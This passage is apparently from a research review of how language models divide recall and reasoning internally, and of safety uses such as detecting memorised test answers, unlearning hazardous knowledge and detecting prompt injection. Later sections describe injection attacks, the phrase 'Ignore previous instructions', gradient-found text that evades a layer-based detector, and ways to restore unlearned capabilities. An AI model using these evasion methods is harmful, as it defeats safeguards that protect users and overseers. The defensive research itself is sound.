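| OLMo2-7B | 19.4 → 25.0 | 19.2 → 20.1 | 11.3 → 16.5 | 11.5 → 12.3 |

The largest gains came on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam. Gains on PopQA and GSM8K were between 0.8 and 4.1 points. In a further test, a positive push raised scores on GSM8K and on a version with altered numbers. A negative push lowered scores on the altered problems but raised them on the MMLU-Pro memory questions. This resembles a double dissociation, since pushes in opposite directions favour different abilities.

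It is less clear which abilities these are. Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o score each MMLU-Pro question for how much reasoning it needs, and put those above 0.5 in the reasoning group. They told it to add 0.5 if a question contains numbers and 0.3 for each calculation step. In one example in the instructions, they describe a legal question as needing several steps of reasoning but score it 0.35, which puts it in the memory group. The direction may therefore separate calculation from everything else.

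The steering experiments also lack a comparison with random directions of the same size. Answers could not exceed 200 tokens, so steering might have raised some scores merely by making answers shorter. In one test, the researchers selected 184 questions that LLaMA3-8B had answered wrongly and whose states lay on the unexpected side. Steering raised accuracy on these questions from 0% to 21%, but accuracy that starts at 0% can only rise, and guessing among MMLU-Pro's ten options would give about 10%.

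*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) tested the idea on Qwen3-0.6B with 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions of similar length. A single direction at layer 18 classified 99.75% of the questions correctly, as did a probe that used all 1,024 numbers in the state. However, a classifier that used only the words of the questions reached 96%, so the direction may largely reflect vocabulary.

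Nabi also compared the model with a publicly available version trained by reinforcement learning. A new direction computed in that version still separated the groups, but its average cosine similarity with the original was only 0.45. Anyone monitoring or steering the trained model would therefore need to recompute the direction. By contrast, Nepal and colleagues found that the critical layers for mathematics were largely the same after such training. A layer is a much coarser unit than a direction, so its role can stay the same while the states inside it change. Nabi compared only one pair of models and did not test whether either direction affects the models' answers.

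### The curvature of the training loss

The training loss measures how badly a model predicts text. Its curvature along a combination of weights is high if a small change to that combination raises the loss steeply. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues used curvature to separate weights used for many texts from weights used for only a few (*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, 2025).

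Each memorised text can depend on combinations of weights that are sharply curved for that text but look flat when averaged over many texts. Suppose one combination helps with each of 100 texts and has a curvature of 1 for each, so its average curvature is 1. Another combination serves only to recite one of the texts, with a curvature of 20 for that text and 0 for the others, so its average is 0.2.

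To estimate the average curvature, the researchers recorded the vectors entering a weight matrix W, and the gradients at its output, over about 20 million tokens. An approximation called K-FAC turns these records into input directions v(j) and output directions u(i), with strengths μ(j) and λ(i). The matrix is then a sum of components:

W = Σ C(i, j) u(i) v(j)ᵀ, where C(i, j) = u(i)ᵀ W v(j)

The curvature of each component is approximately λ(i) μ(j). The researchers kept the highest-curvature components that together made up 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. In OLMo-2 7B, which has 32 layers, they did this to the matrices on the input side of the feed-forward blocks in layers 23, 24 and 25.

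The edit affected different abilities to very different degrees:

| Ability | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering from a source in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

TriviaQA gives the cleanest comparison between recall and in-context retrieval. The edited model kept 83% of its score when it had to answer from memory, but 95% when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia page. The edit also reduced accuracy less on common facts than on rare ones. Accuracy hardly changed for countries' largest cities but fell by 78% for companies' chief executives.

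Arithmetic declined even more than recall. In one GSM8K problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original but gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. Its score on multi-step arithmetic fell from 29.2% to 11.6%, while its score on Boolean expressions, such as "not True and False", rose from 76.4% to 81.2%. Scores on some other logic tasks had little room to fall, including one with seven answer options where the original model scored 15.2%, about the level of guessing. But the edited model's score on a puzzle about who is lying stayed above 82%, so low starting scores do not explain the whole pattern.

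General damage does not explain it either. Merullo and colleagues compared their curvature edit with BalancedSubnet, a method that needs examples of the text to remove. BalancedSubnet made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text than their edit did, but the model kept 98% of its TriviaQA score and 90% of its GSM8K score.

It is unclear whether curvature explains the selective damage. Trimming the smallest components, much as Chen and colleagues did, suppressed recitation in this model about as well as the curvature-based edit did. The simpler edit might have produced the same pattern of damage, but the paper reports no recall, arithmetic or logic scores for it. Merullo and colleagues also say they cannot tell why arithmetic suffers. The model may have memorised sums, or it may calculate them with precise mechanisms that few texts require.

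### Where the divisions agree and conflict

All four proposals divide the model within its layers, so they and a layer map could both be right. Depth also matters in all the experiments on large models. Hong and colleagues found the clearest separation in the middle layers, Shao and Wu avoided the outer layers because damage there always produced nonsense, and Merullo and colleagues searched for the layers where their edit worked best.

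The damaged layers are almost three quarters of the way up OLMo-2 7B, so according to the common claim, damaging them should harm reasoning more than recall. This was true of mathematics but not of logic, which the damage hardly affected. The result therefore cannot confirm or refute the claim until its defenders say which kind of reasoning they mean.

Hong and colleagues find a direction that places mathematics opposite factual recall, whereas Merullo and colleagues find that their curvature edit reduces performance on both. These results could both hold, because the direction describes a model's state after it reads a question, while the edit changes weights that help produce the answer. A model could represent a mathematics problem quite differently from a factual question and still need rarely used weights for both.

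The conflict with Shao and Wu is harder to resolve. The curvature edit left every attention matrix intact, yet the model lost a third of its GSM8K score, so the output projection cannot be sufficient for mathematics. Baeumel and colleagues' work on addition offers a more plausible division of labour, in which attention collects the numbers and feed-forward blocks form the result.

The two experiments on feed-forward weights also had different effects on recall. Trimming made "Spain" more likely, while the curvature edit made factual answers worse. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Madrid's location is a very common fact, and common facts largely survived the curvature edit. The two edits also removed different components, in different models.

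The proposals differ most in how well they predict selective damage:

| Division | Intervention | Mathematics | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | Remove one critical layer | Loses 60–80% | Loses 30% at most |
| Component type | Trim feed-forward matrices | Small gains or losses, depending on the prompt | Improves in one example |
| Output projection | Transplant or train it | Improves in most tests | Not tested |
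| Direction | Push towards reasoning or memory | Improves with a push towards reasoning | Improves with a push towards memory |
| Curvature | Delete low-curvature components | Loses 26–34% | Loses 14–26% |

Removing a critical layer still produces the largest difference between mathematics and recall. Curvature better separates recall from logic and from in-context retrieval. It also comes closest to predicting damage, since the most impaired tasks were those whose internal states relied more on the low-curvature components. Only the steering experiments found effects in both directions, and those experiments need random controls. The selective losses in Fartale and colleagues' table would be stronger evidence than any of this if other researchers could reproduce them.

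These figures come from different models and from interventions of unequal strength. To compare the divisions fairly, an experimenter could intervene on the same model according to each division, adjusting the interventions so that they all worsen its predictions of ordinary text by the same amount. Mathematics, logic, recall and copying could then be tested after each intervention. For example, the experimenter could delete low-curvature components, the smallest components or random ones in layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B. If all three edits harmed recall and arithmetic but spared logic, the location of the damage would explain the pattern better than curvature does.

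## What could a map of layers do for safety analysis?

No division proposed so far reliably separates recall from reasoning, but researchers already suggest uses for a map that could. Fartale and colleagues expect it to help people trace where a model's answers come from and tell reasoning apart from hallucination, in which a model invents facts, but they tested neither use. Other researchers have experimented with related tools for detecting memorised test answers, removing dangerous knowledge and protecting a model from prompt injection.

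### Did the model recall the answer or derive it?

Developers test new models for dangerous capabilities, for instance with questions about growing pathogens. What a high score predicts depends on how the model reached its answers. If it saw the test's questions and answers in training, it may do much worse on new questions. If it recalled facts from textbooks, it can probably answer other questions about the same facts. If it derived the answers, it may also solve problems that no textbook covers, and keeping dangerous texts out of its training data would offer less protection.

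A map that separates only recall from reasoning would group leaked answers with textbook facts, although only leaked answers make a test invalid. For example, *Measuring AI Reasoning* points to an MMLU question that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. A model that recalls the term from a logic textbook has the knowledge the question tests.

He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LogitTrace*, built a detector for memorised problems that follows a model's preferences through its layers. At the position where a numerical answer begins, they used the model's final matrix to convert the residual stream at each layer into token probabilities, and kept only the digits 0 to 9. If P(l, d) is the probability of digit d at layer l, its share is

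p(l, d) = P(l, d) / Σ P(l, j)

where the sum runs over all ten digits. They recorded the ten shares, their entropy, the largest share, and how each of these 12 numbers had changed since the previous layer. A small neural network then learned to distinguish memorised problems from new ones, on the theory that a model settles on a memorised answer in earlier layers.

The memorised problems came from older AIME contests and MATH-500, and the model could complete their text word for word. The new problems came from other, more recent benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-7B, the detector flagged these shares of the problems:

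| Wording | Memorised problems flagged | New problems flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.6% | 5.6% |
| Rephrased | 63.1% | 2.2% |
| Small edits | 60.1% | 1.5% |
| French translation | 20.0% | 1.5% |

The lower hit rates for changed wording are not necessarily mistakes, because the model may no longer recognise a problem in French. A more serious weakness is that the memorised and new problems came from different benchmarks, so the detector could be detecting the benchmark, as Sahoo and colleagues' probes could. It could also be detecting difficulty, since a model may settle early on any easy answer. When the researchers applied a detector to MMLU's mathematics questions, it labelled 94.9% as familiar, and the model's accuracy was 33 points higher on those than on the rest. Either memorisation or easiness would produce that gap.

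In another experiment, He and colleagues ran the detector on the same problems before and after training the model on them for 32 rounds. The share of problems flagged rose from 2.2% to as much as 45.1%. After the training, the model could complete 78.5% of the texts word for word. Training on the problems evidently changed the pattern, although training on other problems might have done so too. The detector still missed more than half of the problems, all of which the model had seen.

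The evidence that memorised answers emerge in the lower layers is weaker. A detector that used only the lowest third of Qwen2.5-7B's layers had an F1 score of 68.7%, compared with 95.2% for all layers. F1 combines the hit rate with precision, the share of alarms that are right. The detector's published error rates imply that about two thirds of the test problems were memorised, so flagging every problem would give an F1 of about 81%.

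### How often is an alarm right?

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if the cases it looks for are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the answers that are of concern and correctly passes 90% of the others, and that 5% of all answers are of concern. Among 1,000 answers, it catches 45 of the 50 that matter but also flags 95 of the other 950. Only 45 of its 140 alarms, or 32%, are right. In general,

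precision = s b / (s b + f (1 − b))

where s is the share of relevant cases that the detector catches, f the share of other cases that it wrongly flags, and b the base rate, the share of all cases that are relevant. Raising s from 90% to 99% increases precision only to 34%, whereas lowering f from 10% to 1% increases it to 83%.

LogitTrace's alarms were correct 97.3% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B's original problems. With the same error rates and a base rate of 5%, they would be correct 47% of the time.

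An evaluator may want to know only what share of a test the model memorised, and can estimate it without trusting individual alarms:

b = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

In the invented example, this gives (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 5%, which is correct. But if the detector's false-alarm rate on this test were actually 14%, the same 140 alarms would be consistent with no memorised answers. LogitTrace's false-alarm rate varied from 1.5% to 14.8% between models and wordings, so an estimate for a new model could easily be wrong by this much.

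Evaluators can also test for memorisation without looking inside the model. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes the logic of one such test. A model that reasons should change its answer when a small edit changes what the question means, and keep its answer when the edit changes only the wording. A model that memorised the original question may repeat the old answer even when the meaning has changed.

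Such tests can also be misleading. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) rewrote MMLU questions so that they describe people or things instead of naming them, and treats a fall in accuracy as a sign of memorisation. But the model has to work out who or what the rewritten question is about before it can recall anything else, so accuracy could fall without any memorisation.

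Still, an evaluator can measure performance on rewritten questions without access to the model's layers, and that performance is close to what the evaluator wants to predict. A detector based on layers would be most useful where new versions of a question are hard to produce, for instance because an expert needs days to write and check each one.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

If facts and reasoning depend on different weights, a developer could erase instructions for making a weapon and keep the model's general abilities. *Large Scale Knowledge Washing*, the 2024 study that tried to erase facts from a set of 332,036, applies this premise to feed-forward blocks. Wang and colleagues look for a change Δ to a block's second matrix that satisfies

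maximise ‖ΔK(w)‖² subject to ‖ΔK‖² / ‖K‖² ≤ β

K(w) contains the keys of the facts to erase, and K contains the keys that occur in ordinary text. The change should therefore disturb the block's output as much as possible for the unwanted facts, while β limits how much it disturbs the output for everything else. The search started from MEMIT, an existing editing method that makes the model end the text where the fact should appear.

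Before the edit, GPT-J could produce 40,182 of the facts. Afterwards it could still produce 14% of these, compared with 25% after MEMIT alone. Its average score on three reasoning tests fell only from 65.6% to 63.9%. But one of the tests was HellaSwag, which Song and colleagues treat as a knowledge task, and another was ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The average may have stayed stable because other knowledge survived, not because the edit separated knowledge from reasoning. The main experiments also did not test whether further training would restore the erased facts.

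That test has since become central to research on unlearning, the removal of knowledge from a trained model. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) explains one version, in which the experimenter makes a model unlearn a set of facts, retrains it on some of them and tests it on the others. If it can answer those again, the knowledge must still have been in its weights, because the retraining did not include it. Deeb and Roger found in 2024 that models recovered more than 88% of the knowledge that leading methods had supposedly removed.

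An attacker may be able to reverse unlearning without having the dangerous facts. One well-known unlearning method, RMU, pushes the model's internal states for hazardous text towards a random direction. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), training a model treated with RMU on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of its hazardous capabilities. The survey also covers the possible explanation that some methods leave the model at a point where a small change to its weights undoes the unlearning.

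Unlearned knowledge can also return by accident when someone adapts the model for another purpose. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes this largely to sentence structure shared by the new training data and the unlearned material. According to the summary in *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026), a model that has unlearned facts about certain fictional authors can recover them after training on questions about different authors, if the questions have the same form. Sometimes the knowledge returns without further training. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) found that many unlearning methods failed once earlier turns of a conversation provided context or corrections, although it tested only two models and multiple-choice questions.

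These results suggest that most current methods block access to knowledge without removing it. Locating the knowledge with a layer map would not solve this problem, because edits work at many layers, including ones where tracing does not locate the fact. Even if a probe did not detect a fact in the lower layers, the model might still contain it, because probes can miss information that the model could use again after training on ten examples.

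A more promising approach is to decide in advance where the model will store dangerous knowledge. In gradient routing, training on texts about a chosen subject updates only a designated part of the network, which developers can later delete. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) applies a related method, SGTM, during a model's initial training. With these methods, developers design the map themselves, so they don't have to infer it from the finished model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) points out that these methods require training a model from the start. It instead proposes moving hazardous knowledge out of an existing model's shared weights and into removable "experts", the separate feed-forward blocks that some models switch between from token to token.

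Even completely removing facts from a model would only stop it from recalling them. A model that can search the web could read the missing facts in a document and use them, and a model that reasons well might derive some of them from what it still knows.

### Separating the request from the lookup

The most developed safety experiment based on layer depth concerns in-context retrieval. *Look Before You Leap* (Variengien and Winsor, 2025) studies prompts that contain a context, such as a story, and a request, such as a question about the story's setting. It examines where the model works out what to look for and where it finds the answer.

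They patched the residual stream at the prompt's last token. Suppose prompt A tells a story about Anna in Valencia and asks for the city, while prompt B tells a story about Tom in Lima and asks for the main character's name. The experimenter runs prompt B but replaces the state at its last token, at one layer, with the state from prompt A. In Pythia-2.8B, which has 32 layers, the result depends on the layer:

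| Layer of the copied state | Answer to prompt B |
|---|---|
| Below 13 | Tom |
| 15–16 | Lima |
| Above 27 | Valencia |

"Lima" combines the question from prompt A with the story from prompt B, so the state copied at layers 15 and 16 must contain the request to find a city but not yet prompt A's answer, "Valencia". Attention heads in later layers then carry out this request on the unchanged story about Tom. The patched model gave such combined answers as accurately as the unpatched model answered ordinary questions.

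Variengien and Winsor repeated the experiment with 18 models, from 125 million to 70 billion parameters, and 15 tasks, including translation, programming and factual recall. They considered only the 106 model-task pairs in which the model was more than 70% accurate. In 98 of these, patching at the best layer gave the combined answer at least 70% of the probability the model normally gives a correct answer. Patching worked even when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other, so the copied state represents the meaning of the request rather than its place in the text. The main exception was a simple pattern-copying task in large models.

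For question answering, patching at some layers between 40% and 80% of the way up had this effect in all the models. The lookup therefore happens in the later layers, which contradicts the claim that retrieval happens in the lower ones. But the result applies only to the last token. The model probably processes much of the question at the question's own tokens, in lower layers, before attention moves the request to the end of the prompt.

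The division also disappears at a finer scale. In Pythia-2.8B, the heads and feed-forward blocks that contributed most directly to the answer overlapped by only 18% on average between two prompts, but by up to 83% between repeated measurements on the same prompt. Some heads retrieved the city only when it was a particular one, such as Cusco. A list of "retrieval components" made from one set of stories could therefore be wrong for another, even if the map by layer still held.

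### Protecting the request from an injection

If the model's state in the middle layers contains the request, an overseer can replace it with one she trusts. Variengien and Winsor had a person check a single prompt that asked for the city in a story. They then copied the model's last-token state from that prompt into every other prompt, including some with text meant to distract the model. Nobody needed to know the correct answers to the other prompts. The table shows accuracy in percent without and with the copied state.

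| Text added to the story | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97 → 100 | 100 → 98 |
| Claim that the next story is set in another city | 0 → 70.5 | 90.5 → 89.5 |
| Russian sentence naming another city, seven times | 84 → 100 | 15.5 → 97.5 |
| Command to give another answer to every question | 100 → 100 | 100 → 98.5 |

The method restored most of the lost accuracy with little harm to performance on ordinary prompts. However, the added text in the last row, which most resembles a typical prompt injection, had no effect on either model even without protection. The successful distractions worked by mentioning another city in a misleading or repetitive way. Pythia models are not trained to follow instructions, so the experiment provides little evidence about assistants that are.

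The protection also covers only the request. If an attacker writes a false city into the story, the model will look up the wrong answer. All the prompts contained the same question, and every answer was a single token. To protect an assistant that summarises web pages, a system would have to identify each user's request, create a safe prompt with the same request, and keep the request in effect over hundreds of tokens. Variengien and Winsor describe these as problems for future work.

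They also tried to detect distractions by copying states in both directions between the trusted and untrusted prompts. If either answer changed, they raised an alarm. For Pythia-12B, this flagged 94% of the prompts with the Russian text and 6% of those with no added text. If 5% of all prompts contained such text, about 45% of the alarms would be correct.

Detection was much worse when the added text named the correct city. The model then gives the right answer, possibly for the wrong reason, and an overseer cannot catch this by checking answers. For Pythia-12B, the method flagged only 36% of these prompts, and it also flagged 21% of those with the command that had no effect.

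### Does the written reasoning match the computation?

Developers would like to learn how a model decided by reading its written reasoning. Fartale and colleagues mention evidence that this text can misrepresent the model's computation as one reason for studying recall and reasoning. But their map cannot show whether a later explanation is accurate, because they measured the model at the last token of the prompt, before it had written anything.

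Suppose a model writes that 8 + 5 = 13 and 13 × 2 = 26, then answers 26. If a probe can find 26 in the model's state at the end of the question, the written steps may be a justification for an answer it already had. An experimenter could replace that early 26 with 30. If the model still wrote the same steps and answered 26, it evidently did not depend on the early value. She could also change the written 13 to 14 and check whether the final answer became 28.

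These tests depend on following one piece of information, and a layer map could at most suggest where to start looking. High activity in a "reasoning layer" would not show whether the model was solving the problem or inventing a plausible explanation, since both require combining information.

An early answer doesn't necessarily show hidden reasoning, either. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, models sometimes solved school mathematics problems with none of their written reasoning available. They could have worked out the answer in their layers or remembered it from training, so the paper also tests how they respond to edited questions.

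### What would a safety argument need?

A safety argument that relies on a map needs the map to be valid for the exact model that people will use. Further training changed the direction that Nabi measured, so it can make a map outdated. This matters for DiRL, a training method that takes such a direction from the base model and keeps it fixed during reinforcement learning, although Nabi did not test whether the change makes DiRL less effective. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) found that probes for whether a model recognises a test work best at different depths in models of different sizes. A developer therefore could not assume that a map built on a small model applies to a larger one.

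Which errors matter also depends on the safety argument. Suppose a developer claims that a model is safe despite a high score on a dangerous-capability test because it had memorised the answers. Labelling a derived answer as memorised would then be the dangerous mistake. LogitTrace mislabelled 14.8% of the new problems in this way for Qwen3-8B. At that rate, if the model had derived 100 correct answers, the developer would wrongly dismiss about 15 of them. Testing the model on new questions would check the claim more directly.

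When a detector has to catch every dangerous case, it is hard to show that it rarely misses one. To claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1%, a developer would need to test it on 299 known dangerous cases with no misses, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. Those cases would also have to resemble the ones that arise in use. The calculation does not cover attackers, who can search for cases the detector misses.

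The experiments described here were not designed to meet this standard, and none comes close. Fartale, Variengien and their colleagues present research results and ideas for applications, not evidence from a decision to release a model. It is unclear whether any developer has reported using a map of recall and reasoning layers in a 2026 system card, the document that describes a new model's safety tests.

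## Where do injected instructions take hold, and does a map help an attacker?

Variengien and Winsor tried to protect a model's request from distracting text, but the Pythia models they used ignored the one command that resembled a real injection. Newer studies use models trained to follow instructions, which often obey injected commands too. These studies locate the layers and heads involved, and several use the findings to build defences. How much these papers would help an attacker depends on what the attacker can access.

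### What an attacker needs to reach

Prompt injection requires the least access, because the attacker only has to place text where the model will read it. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of attacker. A black-box attacker cannot see inside the model and relies on wording, such as "Ignore previous instructions". A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can search for effective text using gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the output. In both cases, the attack is a piece of text that the model processes with its normal weights.

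Tampering changes the computation itself. To overwrite a state at layer 24, an attacker has to control the program that runs the model. To alter the weights, they need write access to the stored file or a way to get other people to download an altered copy. Anyone with this much control can usually change the model's instructions or replace its answers, so they don't need an injection.

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | How a layer map might help |
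|---|---|---|
| Text found by trial and error | A place to put text, and ideally the model's replies | Hardly at all |
| Text found with gradients | The same, plus a copy of the weights | Suggests which internal state to aim for |
| Altered activations | Control of the running model | Suggests where to intervene |
| Altered weights | Write access, or users who download an altered copy | Suggests which weights to change |

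Activation patching tampers with a model's internal states directly. Even if overwriting one state stops the model from obeying an injection, there may be no text that could produce the same state.

Defenders who want to monitor a model's attention or internal states need access to the running model too. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has this access, but a customer who uses a model through an online service usually doesn't.

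### Readable early, controllable late

In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for the depth at which a model commits to obeying an injection. They tested five models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, three of them from the Qwen family. They told each model to act as a customer service assistant and decline unrelated requests, then sent messages that tried to override this role. Qwen3-4B, the model they studied most closely, obeyed 28% of 300 such messages.

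They averaged the model's states over the runs in which it had resisted. Then they reran the successful attacks and, at one layer at a time, replaced the state at the prompt's last token with this average. The flip rate is the share of these attacks that the model now resisted. Qwen3-4B has 36 layers, which the paper numbers from 1:

| Layer | Depth | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3.6% |
| 8 | 22% | 7.1% |
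| 16 | 44% | 15.5% |
| 24 | 67% | 90.5% |
| 28 | 78% | 89.3% |
| 32 | 89% | 85.7% |
| 36 | 100% | 88.1% |

A linear probe could distinguish the attacks from ordinary questions at layer 1, with an AUROC of 1.00. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary question, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. In all five models, patching had little effect in the first 44% of the layers and worked best between 63% and 91% of the way up.

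The most convincing test used prompts that the model sometimes obeyed and sometimes resisted across repeated runs. Inserting the average state from resistant runs at layer 24 raised the share of resistant answers from 57% to 93%. Inserting the average state from obedient runs left the share almost unchanged, at 54%. Differences in wording cannot explain this result, because the prompts were the same.

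However, the experiment shows when the last token's state starts to control the answer, which may be well after the model has begun to treat the injection as an instruction. If an experimenter overwrites that state at layer 8, attention heads in later layers can still read the injection from its earlier positions in the prompt and restore the information. By layer 24, most of that information has already reached the last token, so overwriting its state removes it. Variengien and Winsor found a similar pattern in Pythia-2.8B, where copying the last token's state had no effect below layer 13. Almost any task that depends on earlier text could therefore produce a late jump.

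Wen and colleagues accept part of this. Replacing only the attention output of layer 24, or only its feed-forward output, flipped just 21.4% of the attacks, so they call the layer a point of leverage rather than the place where the model computes its decision. An experimenter could find where the injection enters by blocking attention from the last token to the injected text over a few layers at a time, as Geva and colleagues did for facts.

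The high flip rates near the top also need a control, because almost any large disturbance near the output can stop an attack. Of 23 successful attacks based on the BIPIA benchmark, the average resistant state flipped 69.6% at layer 24, while a random change of the same size flipped 13.0%. At layer 36, both flipped 60.9%.

### Where to place a detector

Wen and colleagues expected a detector to work best at the layer where patching has the most effect. They trained a linear classifier on states from Qwen3-4B and tested it against 100 harmless questions that contained suspicious vocabulary. The AUROC was 0.888 at layer 1, 0.993 at layer 24 and 0.892 at layer 36. They also disguised attacks by replacing letters with digits, as in "1nj3ct". The classifier at layer 1 detected only 13.3% of these, while the classifiers at layers 24 and 36 detected them all.

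This is a good argument against placing a detector near the input, where states still depend heavily on spelling. Wen and colleagues also conclude that layer 24 works best because it contains the decision to comply. But the classifier learned to recognise attacks of any kind, and Qwen3-4B resisted 72% of them. If the classifier flags nearly all of them, it cannot be relying on a decision to comply. More likely, these layers represent what a message means regardless of its spelling. The published comparison covers only three layers, so a detector at layer 16 or 20 might work just as well.

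An attacker who knows about the detector can also weaken it. With the threshold set so that 5% of harmless prompts raised an alarm, the detector at layer 24 caught every ordinary attack. Wen and colleagues then used gradients to find text that lowered the detector's score while the model still followed the injected instructions, and the detector caught only 47.5% of these attacks. The same text barely affected a classifier that uses only the words of a prompt, which caught 62.5% of attacks before and 60.0% after. Combining the two would make evasion harder. But if only one prompt in 100 contained an attack, about 17% of the alarms at layer 24 would be correct.

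The late jump is also much weaker outside the original setting:

| Setting | Highest or typical flip rate | Random change of equal size |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks from two public collections | 12.2% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3-4B with written reasoning | 21% | Not reported |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model (with switchable feed-forward blocks) | 6% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B as an agent, layer 16 | 28% | 31% |

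When a model writes out its reasoning or acts as an agent, using tools over several steps, its shift toward following an injected instruction can be spread over many generated tokens, so changing the state at one token no longer controls the outcome. The evidence for a single decisive layer is weakest for models that reason in writing and use tools, as many current assistants do.

### The focus score

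Attention offers a more direct measure of whether a model draws on its instructions or on the data it is supposed to process. Attention Tracker, a detector that Hung and colleagues published in 2025, measures this at the prompt's last token. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, give the score for one head as

focus = A(instruction) / (A(instruction) + A(data))

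A(instruction) is the total attention weight the head gives to the trusted instruction's tokens, and A(data) is the total for the data. Suppose a head gives 0.30 to the instruction, 0.10 to the data and the remaining 0.60 to formatting tokens, which the score excludes. Its focus is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10), or 0.75. If an injection in the data shifts the weights to 0.08 for the instruction and 0.32 for the data, the focus falls to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.32), or 0.20.

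Attention Tracker uses only the heads whose focus drops sharply on attacks in a small set of training examples. A head is selected if its average focus on clean prompts exceeds its average on attacks by at least four times the sum of the two standard deviations. If these are 0.05 and 0.04, the difference must be at least 0.36. The detector averages the scores of the selected heads and raises an alarm if the result is below a threshold.

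The score can also fall just because the data is long. Suppose a head gives each instruction token three times as much weight as each data token. With 20 tokens of each kind, its focus is 60 / 80, or 0.75. If the data grows to 400 tokens, the focus falls to 60 / 460, or 0.13, even without an injection.

This matters for agents, which often read long tool outputs. Kawasaki and Lee tested Attention Tracker on two parts of AgentDojo, a benchmark in which injections appear in the data that an agent retrieves. Detection was close to chance for most of the model families they tested. Replacing the simple average with a classifier that gives every head its own weight helped on several benchmarks, but detectors trained on other data still did poorly on AgentDojo. Their AgentDojo data contained only about 50 examples, so small differences between methods on it mean little.

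Zhong and colleagues use attention to classify each token of the data separately. Their system, Rennervate, can then delete the tokens it identifies as part of an injection, so the application can still complete the user's task. They report that it outperformed 15 other defences across five models.

### Present or obeyed?

A model may ignore an injection and complete its assigned task. Rejecting every prompt that contains one would then block useful work for no benefit, and would let an attacker disable a service by planting harmless commands in its data.

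Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, therefore trained two linear probes on a ratio almost identical to the focus score, computed for every head. The existence probe predicts whether the data contains an injection, and the breach probe predicts whether the model will follow it. The system, also called BASIS, checks both scores before the model starts to answer and rejects the prompt only if both exceed their thresholds.

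Across six models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the existence probe achieved an average AUROC of 1.000. But its score predicted attack success poorly, with an AUROC of 0.707, compared with 0.953 for the breach probe.

The benefit of BASIS depends on how well the developer's instructions already protect the model. With the plainest instructions, Qwen3-8B resisted 322 of 500 attacks on a sentiment classification task. The existence probe alone rejected all 322, while BASIS rejected 12.4% of them but let through 8 successful attacks. With each of the two most protective sets of instructions, the model resisted all 500 attacks, and BASIS rejected at most one. Averaged over six models and four tasks, BASIS rejected 18.4% of the attacks the model would have resisted and missed about 7% of the successful ones.

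The probes also rely on different heads. For Qwen3-8B, the existence probe uses about 10 heads per task and the breach probe typically uses 100 to 300. For Mistral-Nemo on summarisation, the 7 existence heads are mostly in the lower layers, while many of the 149 breach heads are in the middle and upper layers. This resembles Wen and colleagues' result, but it is not a general rule, since one of the strongest existence heads in Qwen3-8B is in layer 18 of 36. The training method drops heads that add little to those already selected, so the selected heads are enough for a prediction but are not necessarily all the heads that react to an injection.

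Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared five internal detectors on the same prompts. They used 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts for each of two mixture-of-experts models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. A language model judged that 800 attacks succeeded on Qwen and 569 on Gemma. The table shows each detector's AUROC for distinguishing successful and failed attacks from harmless prompts.

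| Detector | What it measures | Qwen: successful / failed | Gemma: successful / failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | Attention to the data | 0.949 / 0.691 | 0.887 / 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | State just before the answer | 0.873 / 0.812 | 0.855 / 0.615 |
| Role Confusion | Whether the data looks like a system message internally | 0.822 / 0.631 | 0.802 / 0.757 |
| Jacobian lens | Words related to attacks | 0.753 / 0.850 | 0.519 / 0.788 |
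| PIShield | State at the prompt's last token | 0.637 / 0.898 | 0.821 / 0.980 |

PIShield, which is trained to separate clean prompts from injected ones, was best at detecting attacks that failed, possibly because obvious injections are easy for both the detector and the model to recognise, so the model rejects them. Attention Tracker was best at detecting attacks that succeeded. On Gemma, PIShield's overall AUROC of 0.935 would look excellent to a developer who tested only for the presence of injections, but PIShield is less reliable for the attacks that do harm.

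A detector's training target and examples appear to matter more than the depth of the layer it reads. PIShield read layer 24 of Qwen and layer 20 of Gemma, while the exposure probe read layers 18 and 10. Both measured the state at the end of the prompt, but the exposure probe was better at detecting successful attacks in both models, so depth does not explain the difference.

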